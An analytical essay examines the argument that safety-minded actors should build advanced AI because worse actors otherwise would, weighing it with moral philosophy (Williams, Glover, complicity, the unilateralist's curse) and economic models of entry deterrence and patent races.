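# The argument that someone worse will build it if we don't: an assessment

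## The argument and what must be true for it to work

The preemption argument is the claim that one should do a risky or harmful thing because otherwise a worse actor will do it. People who found AI companies while warning that AI may be dangerous rely on it heavily. Anthropic states it clearly in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how its Claude models should behave. The company calls its decision to build the technology a "calculated bet", reasoning that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to "cede that ground". OpenAI's founders had made much the same argument about Google in their 2015 emails.

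Groups that test AI models, write standards or publish research can make the same argument, and governments make it about rival states. Each wants to fill a niche, a role such as leading AI developer, trusted tester, accepted standard or main journal. Each also relies on a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if it had stayed out.

In the autumn of 2026, people who mostly agree that advanced AI is dangerous quarreled openly over the argument. In *Against SURA*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) attacked a position he named "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", which holds that careful companies should stop building and their worried employees should resign, whatever competitors do. Alexander's first choice is a global pause. If that fails, he wants the careful companies to stay ahead, pause together when they are close to superintelligence, and use their lead time for safety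 research until less careful rivals are about to catch up.

### Four premises

Written out in full, the argument has four premises, and it fails if any one of them is false.

1. Someone will build the thing whether or not the entrant does.
2. The likely builder is worse than the entrant.
3. The entrant's presence changes who builds it, or how they build it.
4. The harm this prevents is greater than the harm the entrant adds.

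Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, makes the usual case for inevitability in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He writes that the formula for powerful AI is "incredibly simple" and that if one company does not build it, "others will do so nearly as fast". This amounts to claiming that the replacement rate, the share of an actor's output that others would supply if that actor withdrew, is close to 100 percent.

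Nate Sharpe (2025), in *What if we just…didn't build AGI?*, answers that people can choose not to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches capable humans at nearly everything. Sharpe points to other technologies that states have held back from, but grants that these precedents are imperfect and does not think an immediate halt is feasible. Eli Lifland (2026) goes further in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Lifland wants AI research paused as soon as possible to buy time for a deal with China, and resumed only if the talks fail and China seems set on racing. Both objections concern coordinated restraint, though. A founder can accept them and still hold that staying out alone achieves nothing, because a treaty might stop every developer even if one company's withdrawal would not stop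 any others.

The claim that the likely builder is worse has a different weakness, which is that everybody can make it. Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, reduces Alexander's plan to "we are the good guys, and so we should accelerate". Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, finds it functionally the same as the openly nationalist case for racing. The claim may still be true, since some developers surely are more careful than others, but a founder's own conviction is poor evidence for it. William Saunders, in *Principles for the AGI Race*, therefore looks for rules that would help people tell whether racing is the best path or "a hubristic self-delusion".

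The argument also depends on what "worse" means. Matthew Barnett, commenting on Sharpe's essay, argues that extinction would kill the builders along with everyone else, so companies that seem reckless may just estimate the risks and benefits differently. If Barnett is right, evidence might change a rival's conduct more easily than a new competitor would. This reasoning doesn't apply to a rival that is malicious or would accept almost any risk for the commercial prize.

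### Displacement and influence on rivals

An entrant can make a difference by displacing a worse actor, which stays out, leaves or shrinks because a better one has entered. It can also influence how its rivals behave. In that case, the worse actor still builds, perhaps with stronger safeguards.

Displacement is in tension with inevitability. A simple recipe, abundant money and many competent teams make it nearly certain that somebody will build if the entrant abstains, but they also make it likely that those teams will build even if the entrant joins them. In a passage that StanislavKrym (2026) posted to the forum LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei says the leading US companies are usually within a few months of one another, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months. A few months is not much displacement, and it's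 also roughly all the time that Alexander's plan would have.

Founders often begin with displacement and later defend influence. The sentence about ceding ground uses displacement language and cites Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), an early account of why the company exists. Andy Matuschak, in notes titled *Anthropic - Core Views on AI Safety*, complained that this essay never discusses how Anthropic's actions would affect other labs, or why they would pay attention to its safety work. Amodei (2026) does discuss this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He says that the company's "race to the top" means showing that responsible practices are possible and using market-like pressure to spread them, so that total risk ends up lower than if Anthropic did not exist. He denies that it means building safe AI before others build unsafe AI. Amodei presents this as the plan from the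 start. Whether or not it was, the two versions need different evidence, because proof that rivals copied a safety practice does not show that any rival stayed out.

Another version of the argument applies to organisations already in the field. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, version 3 (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, warns that if one developer paused while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The policy also states that this situation has not yet arisen. This reasoning supports staying in the field, which is a separate decision from entering it. The argument can be bad when a lab is founded and become good later, because by then the lab has trained staff who can work elsewhere and shown investors that the business exists, and leaving would undo neither.

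### How the niche changes the argument

A frontier lab trains AI models at or near the highest current capability. An evaluation organisation tests such models for dangerous abilities or unsafe behaviour. The founders of a frontier lab, an evaluation organisation, a standards body and a journal would each put the argument differently.

| Who enters | "If we stay out…" | The harm feared |
|---|---|---|
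| Frontier lab | a less careful company will lead | a dangerous model with poor safeguards |
| Evaluation organisation | labs will turn to a laxer tester | unsafe models released with a clean report |
| Standards body | industry will adopt a weaker rule | poor practice that counts as compliance |
| Research venue | the field will gather around a journal with worse judgement | unsound work trusted, hazardous work spread |
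| Country | China will build it first | an authoritarian state with overwhelming power |

How much an entrant displaces others depends on how many participants the field has room for and who chooses them. One lab's training run prevents another's only to the extent that the two compete for chips, staff, customers and money. Displacement is more likely with standards, because firms gain from using the same one as others, and an early standard may leave little room for a second. A strict journal can reject bad papers, but their authors can submit them elsewhere.

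Where labs pick their own evaluators, a strict one displaces a lax one only if somebody outside the lab, such as a regulator or a large customer, insists on strictness. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, naming the nonprofit METR as an example and citing the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Bank supervisors, however, answer to the state. According to Anthropic's policy log, the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to be independent of its investors, has had the power since April 2026 to approve the company's selection of external reviewers for its risk reports. This power is a check, but the company still selects the reviewers.

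The national version of the argument has the widest political reach. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) attributes to both Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, the view that a more democratic world depends on democracies developing AGI before authoritarian states do. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) collects similar statements from US senators of both parties. Critics doubt the premise. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) includes a passage that calls the US–China race largely "a fiction" and says the real contest is between American companies. The picture in late 2026 is more mixed. In *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), Jacques Thibodeau, who posts as jacquesthibs, reports that Chinese lab leaders now talk openly about AI that improves itself, and that the Communist Party's theory journal has warned that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival.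 Thibodeau's impression is that Chinese companies take human-level AI seriously and superintelligence much less so.

Suppose China would build it, though. Carl Shulman, in another comment on Sharpe's essay, argues that a unilateral American slowdown would narrow the gap and leave both countries less room to slow down for safety when it matters most. A commenter called Larks replied that this would not hold if China gained a lead long enough to be cautious, felt less need to hurry and paused too, or slowed down because it had been copying American models. Shulman thought the first two unlikely, and in the third case expected China to slow down less than the United States. Even if Shulman is right, he has given a reason for the United States to have frontier labs, and it would still have several if any one of them had never existed, so a founder who cites China still has to explain what one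 more American lab changes.

### What entry costs

A lab that enters the field does some harm itself, because even a careful lab can train a dangerous model. It may cause more harm by influencing what other people do.

Induced entry occurs when others enter because the first entrant showed them how, trained their staff or alarmed them. The founding dates in *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) are suggestive but prove little alone, because a common cause, such as visible technical progress, would produce the same cluster: DeepMind in 2010, OpenAI in 2015, then Anthropic, Mistral, xAI, DeepSeek, 01.AI and Moonshot all between 2021 and 2023. Alarm can also induce states to enter. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) finds that China is not obviously racing but warns that it may feel compelled to if the race narrative takes hold. Extra entrants matter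 even when each is restrained. In the calibrated cases of *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a mathematical model of competing labs, adding labs can lower the share of computing power each devotes to research, but total risk still rises.

Acceleration means the activity arrives sooner than it would have without the entrant. Amodei writes in his November essay that the race to the top works better for a company in the lead, but he concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

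Finally, legitimation happens when an activity becomes more accepted because a respected actor does it. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of US Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, reports that Altman testified that AI could do the world significant harm but took its arrival for granted. Senator Richard Blumenthal shared this assumption and said a pause would not happen. The study can't show that Altman's testimony persuaded Blumenthal, who may have already thought so. But if developers' confidence does persuade legislators that restraint is hopeless, their claims that AI is inevitable are partly what makes it inevitable.

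### The accounting

Let p0 be the chance that the worse actor builds if the entrant stays out, and p1 the chance if the entrant comes in. H is the harm if the worse actor builds, and g is the part of that harm that disappears because it then behaves better. Without entry, the expected harm is p0·H. With entry it is p1·(H − g), plus the costs of entry. Subtracting the second amount from the first gives:

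**Net harm avoided = (p0 − p1)·H + p1·g − own harm − harm from induced entry − harm from acceleration**

The product (p0 − p1)·H measures displacement, and p1·g measures influence on rivals. Legitimation has no term of its own because it works by drawing in entrants, speeding up the work or weakening the rules, and a separate term would count those effects twice.

In an invented example of the formula, H is 100, p0 is 0.9 and g is 5, while own harm is 10, harm from induced entry is 10 and harm from acceleration is 5.

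| p1 | Displacement | Influence | Costs | Net harm avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 10 | 4 | 25 | −11 |
| 0.3 | 60 | 1.5 | 25 | +36.5 |

With these figures, entry breaks even when p1 is about 0.68, so the entrant has to cut the worse actor's chance of building by about 22 percentage points. An entrant that displaces nobody would have to remove about 28 of the 100 units of harm through influence alone. The result depends mainly on p0 − p1, which nobody can observe directly because we see only what happens after the choice each entrant actually makes.

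Adding the harms up is a simplification. If two labs each have an independent 50 percent chance of ending civilisation, their combined chance is 75 percent rather than 100, because civilisation can end only once. Acceleration may also raise H by leaving less time for safety work. A new competitor's influence can also be harmful, making g negative, if it pushes rivals to cut corners.

"Staying out" can also take several forms. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Geoffrey Irving, 2026) describes a lab that halts capability research, moves those staff to alignment and product work, and resumes if nobody follows. A would-be founder could campaign for regulation. p0 should be estimated for the best available alternative, which may give a lower value than doing nothing.

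Much of the dispute in late 2026 is about which numbers to put in. Alexander compares supporting the more careful lab to voting for the lesser of two evils, or to supplying Ukraine's army in a war it did not want. In an election, one side's gain is the other's loss, so displacement is almost automatic. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Ben Pace, 2026) quotes these comparisons and responds with a citizens' militia that plans to overthrow the Mexican government before the drug cartels can, and then restore democracy. The militia would do the same kind of harm it wants to prevent, and forming it wouldn't disarm the cartels. Building a frontier model looks closer to Pace's case in both respects, unless the careful lab's lead is long enough to change what the other labs do.

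Different kinds of evidence bear on different terms. Moral philosophy bears on whether harm one causes should weigh the same as harm others cause, which is an assumption built into the formula. Economic models of market entry, and market data on early entrants, bear on p0 − p1 and on induced entry. Models of AI races bear on acceleration and on whether g is positive. Laboratory experiments can show how people behave when they believe someone else will act anyway, and so whether that belief helps raise p0. Cases in which a supplier withdrew are the most direct evidence of the replacement rate, and cases in which a feared rival turned out weaker than expected show how far founders may overestimate p0. The records of AI labs bear on g, induced entry and acceleration, though there is only one history to study. Rating agencies, certification schemes and journals offer more cases, and those in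 which a strict body and a lax one competed for the same niche are useful for p1 and g.

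## Does it matter morally that someone else would do it?

Philosophers often discuss the preemption argument through an example Bernard Williams invented for *Utilitarianism for and against* (1973), which he wrote with J. J. C. Smart. George, a chemist, has just finished his doctorate and can't find work. His health is poor, he has small children, and his wife's job is straining the whole family. An older chemist offers to get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons. The older man isn't keen on them either, but says the laboratory will carry on regardless, and that if George refuses, the post will go to a man with no scruples who would probably push the research along faster.

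Williams stipulates most of what a founder would have to prove: the research will happen, the other candidate is worse, and only one person can hold the post, so George would displace him completely by taking it. A utilitarian, who judges acts by their total effect on well-being, concludes that George should take the job, but Williams thinks this is wrong.

### Integrity

Williams objects to what he calls negative responsibility, the doctrine that people are just as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do. Anyone who cares only about outcomes has to accept it, because the same weapon is equally bad whether George or the other man develops it. But George's opposition to these weapons may be part of what his life is about. The utilitarian expects him to set it aside whenever other people's plans mean that doing so would produce a better outcome, so what George does depends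 on the keener man's ambitions. Williams calls this "in the most literal sense, an attack on his integrity".

Williams doesn't base his case on George's guilty feelings, because if taking the job is best, a utilitarian has to regard the guilt as irrational and give it little or no weight. He also doesn't rely on the precedent George would set, since George is too obscure for anyone to copy. A well-known founder can't claim to be that obscure, and Williams grants that precedents have real effects when the act is public and the person has standing.

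Integrity does not always outweigh the consequences of refusing. In Williams's other example, a traveller called Jim comes upon soldiers who are about to shoot twenty captives. Their captain offers to free nineteen if Jim kills one. Williams thinks the utilitarian is probably right that Jim should accept, though not obviously so. A founder who thinks AI could kill everyone faces stakes more like Jim's than George's, which makes integrity a weaker reason to stay out. But Jim knows what the soldiers will do if he refuses, while the founder is guessing what rivals will do. The captives are also begging Jim to accept, whereas most of the people exposed to the risk from AI have had no say.

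### Small differences and no difference

Jonathan Glover, who was much more sympathetic to the utilitarian side, discussed a similar case of a weapons scientist in his 1975 paper "It makes no difference whether or not I do it". He saw that the excuse, if it worked, would also cover hired killers and people who run gas chambers, since somebody can always be found to do those jobs. He therefore separated the claim that one's act makes very little difference from the claim that it makes none.

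Some differences only look small beside a huge problem. Saving one person from a famine matters as much as saving one person anywhere else. For differences too small to notice, Glover distinguished two kinds of threshold. An election has an absolute threshold, so a candidate who needs 1,001 votes to win gains nothing from the 1,000th. A power shortage has only a discrimination threshold, the point at which people can notice a change. One person's heater might leave a town without electricity for an extra hundredth of a second. Nobody would notice, but the harm is real and grows with every heater.

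Glover proposed a principle of divisibility for harms of this second sort. If a hundred similar acts together cause a noticeable harm, each one causes a hundredth of it. His example is a village where a hundred armed bandits each steal one villager's lunch. A week later they return, and each takes one bean from every villager's bowl of a hundred beans. The villagers go just as hungry, but no bandit has perceptibly harmed any one villager. Anyone who counts imperceptible harms as zero has to say that the second raid was innocent.

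The principle of divisibility applies well to AI acceleration. If ten labs together bring dangerous AI forward by a year, each accounts for roughly five weeks, and a lab can't defend itself by saying that five weeks is hard to detect. But the principle doesn't answer George's older colleague, who claims that the total harm would be the same or worse without George, because another man would do George's share.

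Glover argued that two familiar replies to this claim fail. One is to ask what would happen if everybody did the same. Following the philosopher David Lyons, he pointed out that a consequentialist has to describe the act in full, including the fact that an equally qualified person would otherwise take the job, and that this leads to the same answer as before. The other reply appeals to fairness. He thought fairness condemns letting others push a car uphill, but not skipping a vote when one's party will win anyway.

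Glover put more trust in side effects. A scientist who refuses the job might do useful research elsewhere. A refusal on principle may slightly lower the standing of weapons work among colleagues, and it leaves the scientist free to campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. Someone who takes the job intending to work slowly has to keep up a deception every day, and the habit may spread. He also warned of spirals, in which each person's choice affects how many others make the same one, as in a run on a currency. In the terms used for AI labs, these are the harms of legitimation and induced entry, and the value of the best alternative to entering.

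Glover accepted the excuse where the side effects are too weak to outweigh it. He thought an obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might be right to take the weapons job. He added, half-jokingly, that people who accept the argument should sometimes keep quiet about it, since others will use it badly. AI companies have instead made it part of their public case.

### Harm and responsibility

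The consequentialist case for acting also appeals to people who aren't strict utilitarians. MacAskill (2014), in *Replaceability, career choice, and making a difference*, argued that every moral theory should count making a difference as one important consideration. It would be strange to advise George without caring at all how many people the weapons might kill. The same reasoning is convenient for governments and companies. Tony Blair used it to defend British arms exports in 2002, and mining companies have used it in court to defend new coal mines. Butterflies and Wheels, in *If I don't do it somebody else will*, replied to Blair that even consequentialist theories can't justify this form of argument. That is too strong, because Glover, a consequentialist, accepted the argument in some cases.

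People who think George should refuse the job often cite Solzhenitsyn, who said that the lie may come into the world, but not through him. Glover thought this gave too much weight to one's own virtue, because other people may suffer as a result of the refusal. This is the best reply to the appeal to integrity, and it is strongest when there are many victims and the worse actor is certain to act. But Williams had a good answer to the charge that George is squeamish, which is that it treats his reluctance as merely an unpleasant feeling, when George takes it as a sign that the job is wrong. Glover countered that people can examine such a feeling, find that it conflicts with their other convictions, and discount it without losing their sense of who they are. He's right that people can do this, but that doesn't show that George should.

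Complicity is a separate objection that applies even if George has no deep commitments. Gardner's *Complicity and Causality* (2007) argues that nobody can take part in another person's wrong without contributing to it causally. George would contribute causally, because he would work on the research himself. Carolina Sartorio goes further and argues that people can be responsible even for things they don't cause, so George is implicated on either view.

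What would have happened otherwise determines whether an act makes things worse, but it doesn't change who did it. Suppose two gunmen want the same man dead. One shoots him, and the other would have fired a second later. The shot made almost no difference to how long the victim lived, but the first gunman still killed him. If "someone else would have done it" were an excuse, the second gunman could have used it too had he fired first, so nobody would be responsible for a murder that both men were ready to commit.

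Ordinary judgements are more mixed. In *If not me, then who?*, Wu and Gerstenberg (2024) model people as assigning more responsibility to someone who is harder to replace, though this describes how people assign responsibility rather than how they should.

The fact that someone else would do it can justify an act, but the act is still the responsibility of the person who does it. If George takes the job and people die, he may be able to tell their families that the other man would have killed more, but not that he had nothing to do with the deaths. He also has to keep checking that the justification holds, because if the keener man moves into another field, George loses it but will still have made the weapons.

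### When many people reason alike

Unlike George, who decides alone, founders, investors and engineers decide in groups whose members read the same essays and face nearly the same choice. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows how such a group can go wrong even when everybody in it means well.

Suppose four people could each launch a project whose true value to the world is −1. None of them knows the true value, and their estimates are −1.9, −1.2, −0.8 and +0.3. The average is −0.9, so as a group they are close. The three with negative estimates don't launch the project, but the fourth does. Because one launch is enough, the most optimistic person decides the outcome for everyone.

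Suppose each person's estimate of a project's value equals the true value plus an independent random error, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. If the project is worth −1, a person will wrongly judge it positive when their error exceeds +1, which has a probability of about 0.16. If N people each act on their own estimate, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.84^N.

| People able to act | Chance that at least one goes ahead |
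|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 10 | 82% |

The physicist Joseph Rotblat is one of the possible examples in the Bostrom paper. In 1939 he realised that uranium might sustain an explosive chain reaction, and he decided to tell no one. He changed his mind when war broke out, because the Germans were probably working on a bomb. He confided in colleagues, which set off the British bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat, and left the Manhattan Project.

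Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people in this position hold back more than their own estimate suggests. In one version of their model, where projects are as likely to be good as bad, four people do best if each acts only when they estimate the project's value to be above 1, rather than above 0. They could also pool their information or take a vote. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they suspended research on recombinant DNA until a conference could agree on guidelines.

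The unilateralist's curse only partly fits the preemption argument. Bostrom and colleagues assume that a project is worth the same whoever carries it out, but a founder who claims to be safer denies this. They also assume that everyone is altruistic, and a vote among careful people won't stop a reckless company. The curse applies most directly to whoever enters a niche first. For later entrants it works more as a selection effect, since people who overrate their own carefulness are more likely to found labs than people who underrate it.

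The table also shows how a bad project can become inevitable among well-meaning people. If ten others could build it first, a founder can truthfully say there is an 82 percent chance that one of them will. All eleven will build it if each takes this as a reason to build first.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues against too much deference. It cites Bostrom and colleagues' admission that history doesn't clearly favour conformity, since dissidents and whistleblowers have often been right. Neither side has counted the cases, and Bostrom and colleagues reply that successes may be easier to remember. They add that earlier societies may have been so deferential that a bias towards acting alone did them good.

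A related objection is that people who reason alike are in effect choosing a policy for the whole group, so each should ask what would happen if they all followed it. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic who also funds AI safety work, maintains that his money made little difference, because prominent AI founders have no trouble raising funds and venture capitalists would probably have backed Anthropic anyway. But he has conceded that this criticism of his investments is fair under functional decision theory, which holds that people should choose as if they were deciding for everyone who reasons the same way.

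Wei Dai, who declined a chance to invest in Anthropic, doubts that the theory applies so widely. People differ in their values, attitudes to risk and much else, so the group whose choices are correlated may contain little more than copies of oneself. Dai's other reasons for declining included not wanting to signal approval of the company and fearing becoming biased in its favour.

How much the objection matters depends on who the replacements are. Suppose, hypothetically, that others would replace 95 percent of the money if one worried investor withdrew, but only 60 percent if all the worried investors did. Each could say that withdrawing would remove only 5 percent of their own contribution, even though withdrawing together would remove 40 percent of the group's. If the replacements are venture capitalists who never worried about AI, they would replace about 95 percent in both cases, and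 Tallinn has conceded more than he needed to. The objection is harder for founders and early staff to escape if their likely replacements share their worries and have heard the same argument. It doesn't require an unusual decision theory, because people who exchange advice and copy one another have an ordinary causal influence on each other's choices.

### Who is the safer builder?

For the preemption argument to hold, a new lab only has to be safer than the one it displaces. If five founders each claim to be the safest, at least four are wrong, but four could truthfully claim to be safer than the worst. They would also have to show that the worst lab is the one that will shrink. A new company may well take its staff and money from the most careful lab instead, because like-minded people work there.

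In Williams's story, the older chemist, rather than George, compares the two candidates. He knows something of both men and has no job of his own at stake. The claim that a founder would be better than a rival deserves more trust when it comes from people with similar knowledge and no stake in the outcome, or when the rival openly dismisses the danger or has a record of ignoring it. Promises count for more if the founder made them before there was money to lose and if outsiders can enforce them. The founder also has to remain the better choice years later, under competition, when the dangerous decisions arrive. A founder who sincerely makes this argument should be willing to step aside for a rival with better evidence of the same kind.

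### Whether anyone really is replaceable

We can settle by argument alone whether being replaceable would excuse George, but whether he is replaceable depends on how many chemists want the job and what they would do without it. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, showed that working this out takes more than comparing George with the next candidate. If George takes the post, the keener man goes somewhere else and displaces somebody there, who moves on in turn, and the consequences of George's choice include every step in the chain. The keener man might end up selling paint, or he might run a weapons programme in another laboratory, in which case George has only kept him out of this one.

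The careers charity 80,000 Hours did much to promote this way of thinking but later cautioned readers against relying on it. In *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* (2015), it advised that being confident a job makes little difference requires a much more detailed analysis, like the one it had done for doctors. It added that people who fit a job well are probably not especially replaceable, which is a problem for founders who claim both rare talent and no effect on whether the thing gets built. A job applicant can ask the employer what it would do without them, but a founder has to work out from how markets behave whether rivals would stay away.

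## Economic models of entering first to keep a rival out

Economists have spent decades studying how firms keep rivals out of a market, mostly because they worried about monopoly. In their models, a firm that deters entry usually harms its customers through higher prices. The founder of a careful AI lab wants to deter entry for a different reason. The models show what conditions this would require, but not whether the market for AI meets them.

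### Making a threat believable

A firm can threaten to flood the market if anyone else enters. Once a rival has entered, though, flooding the market hurts both firms, and the first would usually do better to cut output and share the market. Older theory assumed that the rival expected the first firm to keep producing as before, according to a University of Ferrara lecture on Dixit's *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence* (1979, published as an article in 1980). Dixit asked how the first firm's earlier decisions could give the rival good reason to expect this. One way is a sunk commitment, meaning spending that the firm can't recover.

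In an invented market, the price is 15 minus the total number of units sold. Each unit needs capacity that costs 3, and there are no other running costs. A firm on its own sells 6 units at a price of 9 and earns 36, before the cost of setting up. If a second firm enters and both then choose how much capacity to buy, each sells 4 units at a price of 7 and earns 16.

Now suppose the first firm has already bought capacity for 6 units and can't resell it. Using that capacity costs nothing more, so the firm's best choice is to go on selling 6 units after the rival arrives. The rival's best reply is to sell 3. The price falls to 6 and the rival earns only 9. If setting up costs 12, the rival stays out, though it would have entered against an uncommitted firm. If the first firm could resell its capacity at full price, it would cut back to 4 units when the rival came, so the rival would enter. Buying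 capacity for 8 units would deter the rival no more than capacity for 6, because the first firm would leave the extra capacity idle.

Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare distinguish blockaded, deterred and accommodated entry. In the slides' example, a rival with set-up costs above 16 is blockaded, meaning it stays out without any special effort by the first firm. If the rival's costs are between 9 and 16, the first firm can deter it by sinking money into capacity. Below 9, the first firm has to accommodate the rival because no credible choice of capacity will keep it out.

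According to the slides, a deterring firm should also cut its costs further than it otherwise would, limit advertising that enlarges the whole market, and avoid making its product different from the rival's. A safety-focused lab is likely to break the last two rules. It tells the public how powerful AI will become, which may attract customers and investors to the whole industry, and it sells itself as the careful option, which leaves customers who want something else to its competitors.

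### Room for one and room for three

The number of firms a niche can support depends on the set-up cost and how fast each firm's profit falls as others enter. In the invented market, if nobody commits capacity in advance, one firm alone earns 36, two earn 16 each, three earn 9 each and four earn 5.76 each. Only one firm can enter profitably if setting up costs 20, but three can if it costs 8.

Suppose a careful firm can enter first, and one worse rival is waiting.

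| | Room for one | Room for three |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up cost | 20 | 8 |
| Rival's profit after set-up, careful firm absent | 16 | 28 |
| Rival's profit after set-up, careful firm present | −4 | 8 |
| Rival's choice once the careful firm is in | stay out | enter |
| Total units sold without the careful firm | 6 | 6 |
| Total units sold with the careful firm | 6 | 8 |

The careful firm displaces the rival completely if the market has room for only one firm, but if there is room for three, it displaces nobody and the activity grows by a third. Sinking money into capacity wouldn't keep the rival out, since it would still earn 9 against a set-up cost of 8. In the accounting formula from the first section, with the same invented harms (H of 100, g of 5 and costs of 25), entry avoids 75 units of harm in the first case and adds 20 in the second.

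If three rivals were waiting for the three places, the careful firm would keep one of them out by entering. Nothing in the model makes that rival the most reckless, and it would more likely be the slowest or the one with the highest costs.

### Outbidding a rival

In 1982 Richard Gilbert and David Newbery modelled entry as an auction. A monopolist and a challenger compete for a patent that is the challenger's only way into the market, and whoever spends more on research wins it for certain. Let V be the monopolist's profit if it stays alone, V_I its profit if it has to share the market, and V_C the challenger's profit after entering. The challenger will pay up to V_C. The monopolist will pay up to V − V_I, which is what it would lose by sharing. It therefore wins when

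**V − V_I > V_C, or equivalently V > V_I + V_C**

This normally holds, because two competing firms earn less between them than one firm earns alone. In the invented market, a monopolist earns 36, while two competing firms earn 16 each, or 32 together. The monopolist will therefore pay up to 20 to keep the challenger out, and the challenger will pay no more than 16 to get in.

The result favours the incumbent. Salant (1984), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, describes their thesis as one in which a monopolist who is bad at research can outspend better rivals. A reckless incumbent could outspend a careful newcomer for the same reason, since the bids depend on profits and not on how careful the bidder is.

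The incumbent's advantage also disappears quickly when a challenger has several ways to enter. Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, considers N patents, each of which would let the challenger enter. The monopolist has to win them all, so it needs V − V_I to exceed N times V_C. With two patents in the invented market, it would have to spend 32 to protect 20. Vickers finds that in a standard market of this kind the monopolist preempts only if N is below 5/4, which in practice means a single patent. Fiercer competition after entry raises that limit, because a challenger who expects a price war will pay less to enter. If new patents keep appearing, the monopolist also has to keep paying.

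Published methods, departing staff, rented chips and downloadable models can each help a newcomer enter frontier AI, and no lab can buy them all up. The field also has several incumbents, which creates a free-rider problem that Vickers analyses. Keeping a newcomer out benefits every existing firm, so each would like another to pay for it.

### When research is a gamble

Reinganum (1983), in *Uncertain innovation and the persistence of monopoly*, dropped the assumption that the biggest spender always wins. In the model, research spending determines a firm's success rate, h, and the probability that the firm has made the discovery by time t is 1 − e^(−ht). If h is 0.5 a year, the firm has a 39 percent chance of succeeding within one year and 63 percent within two.

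Suppose the discovery would make the old product obsolete, so that whichever firm makes it takes the whole market. The challenger has no existing profits to lose by succeeding, but the incumbent would end the profits it is still making from the old product. The incumbent is therefore in less of a hurry and spends less on research. In the auction, the incumbent couldn't keep its old position by holding back, because one of the two firms was certain to get the new technology, but here it keeps that position until someone's research succeeds.

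The reversal does not always hold. In *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (2006), a survey of this literature, Gilbert notes that the incumbent may invest at more than twice the challenger's rate if the old product remains a good substitute for the new one. Gilbert and Newbery also replied to Reinganum that the results differed because of who moves first, not because of uncertainty. Vickers reviewed the dispute and found no entirely satisfactory assumption about the order of moves when each firm must fix its spending at the start.

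New frontier models tend to replace older ones quickly, so AI is closer to Reinganum's case than to the auction. A lab that leads today, careful or not, can't assume its challengers have less reason to invest than it does.

A head start might still discourage a rival. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* describes two extremes in the earlier models. If discovery is certain, an arbitrarily small advantage lets the leader preempt its rival, but if past research has no effect on the current chance of success, no firm can ever pull ahead. Vickers studies races between these extremes, with several uncertain stages, and finds that firms compete hardest when they are close together. In one of these models, both firms ease off markedly once one has a lead. This gives some support to Alexander's hope that a careful lab could get ahead and then use its lead for safety, but the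 lab would first have to go through the stage where everyone works hardest. The firms also may not ease off, since Gilbert also describes simulations by Ulrich Doraszelski in which the trailing firm spends more than the leader to catch up.

### Firms that would rather leave

A firm can fill a niche and still fail to deter rivals, because it may prefer to leave when one enters. *Credible Spatial Preemption* (Judd, 1985) studies a firm that sells several related products and can withdraw any of them.

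Suppose a company sells a chatbot and a coding assistant, and a rival launches a nearly identical coding assistant. A price war leaves neither firm making money on coding. The cheap coding assistants also draw customers away from the chatbot, whose profit drops from 14 to 10. If the company withdraws its coding assistant, the rival can raise its price, and the chatbot's profit recovers to 14. The company will therefore withdraw unless leaving costs more than the 4 it would regain. A rival that understands this will enter even though the company already sells a coding assistant.

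Judd finds that this problem is worse when the products are close substitutes, when leaving costs little and when two sellers of the same product compete fiercely. Fierce competition helps the monopolist in the auction, but here it also gives the monopolist a reason to withdraw. *A note on credible spatial preemption in an entry–exit game* (Murooka, 2013) shows that the first firm can still deter entry if it occupies enough locations around a circular market. In an earlier version, the number was five stores or more.

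A large rival may even force the first firm out. Ramey's *Capacity, Entry, and Forward Induction* adds fixed costs that a firm can avoid by quitting. The rival can then commit to so much capacity that the first firm leaves, and the first firm typically has to start smaller to prevent this. A start-up that rents its computing power and competes with a company that owns its data centres may be in the first firm's position.

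These results are a problem for labs that promise to stop if their models become too dangerous. Judd's firm leaves to protect its profits, while a careful lab would leave to protect the public, but the motive doesn't matter to a rival, which only needs to know that the lab may leave. A lab's willingness to stop is much of what makes it careful, but it also makes the lab less able to deter rivals from entering.

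### The rush to be first

A founder who wants to preempt a rival may face a rival who wants to do the same. *On the diffusion of new technology* (1981) describes how each firm must weigh the profits it gives up by waiting against the chance that the technology will become cheaper to adopt. Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, work out what happens when each firm can watch the other and adopt before it does.

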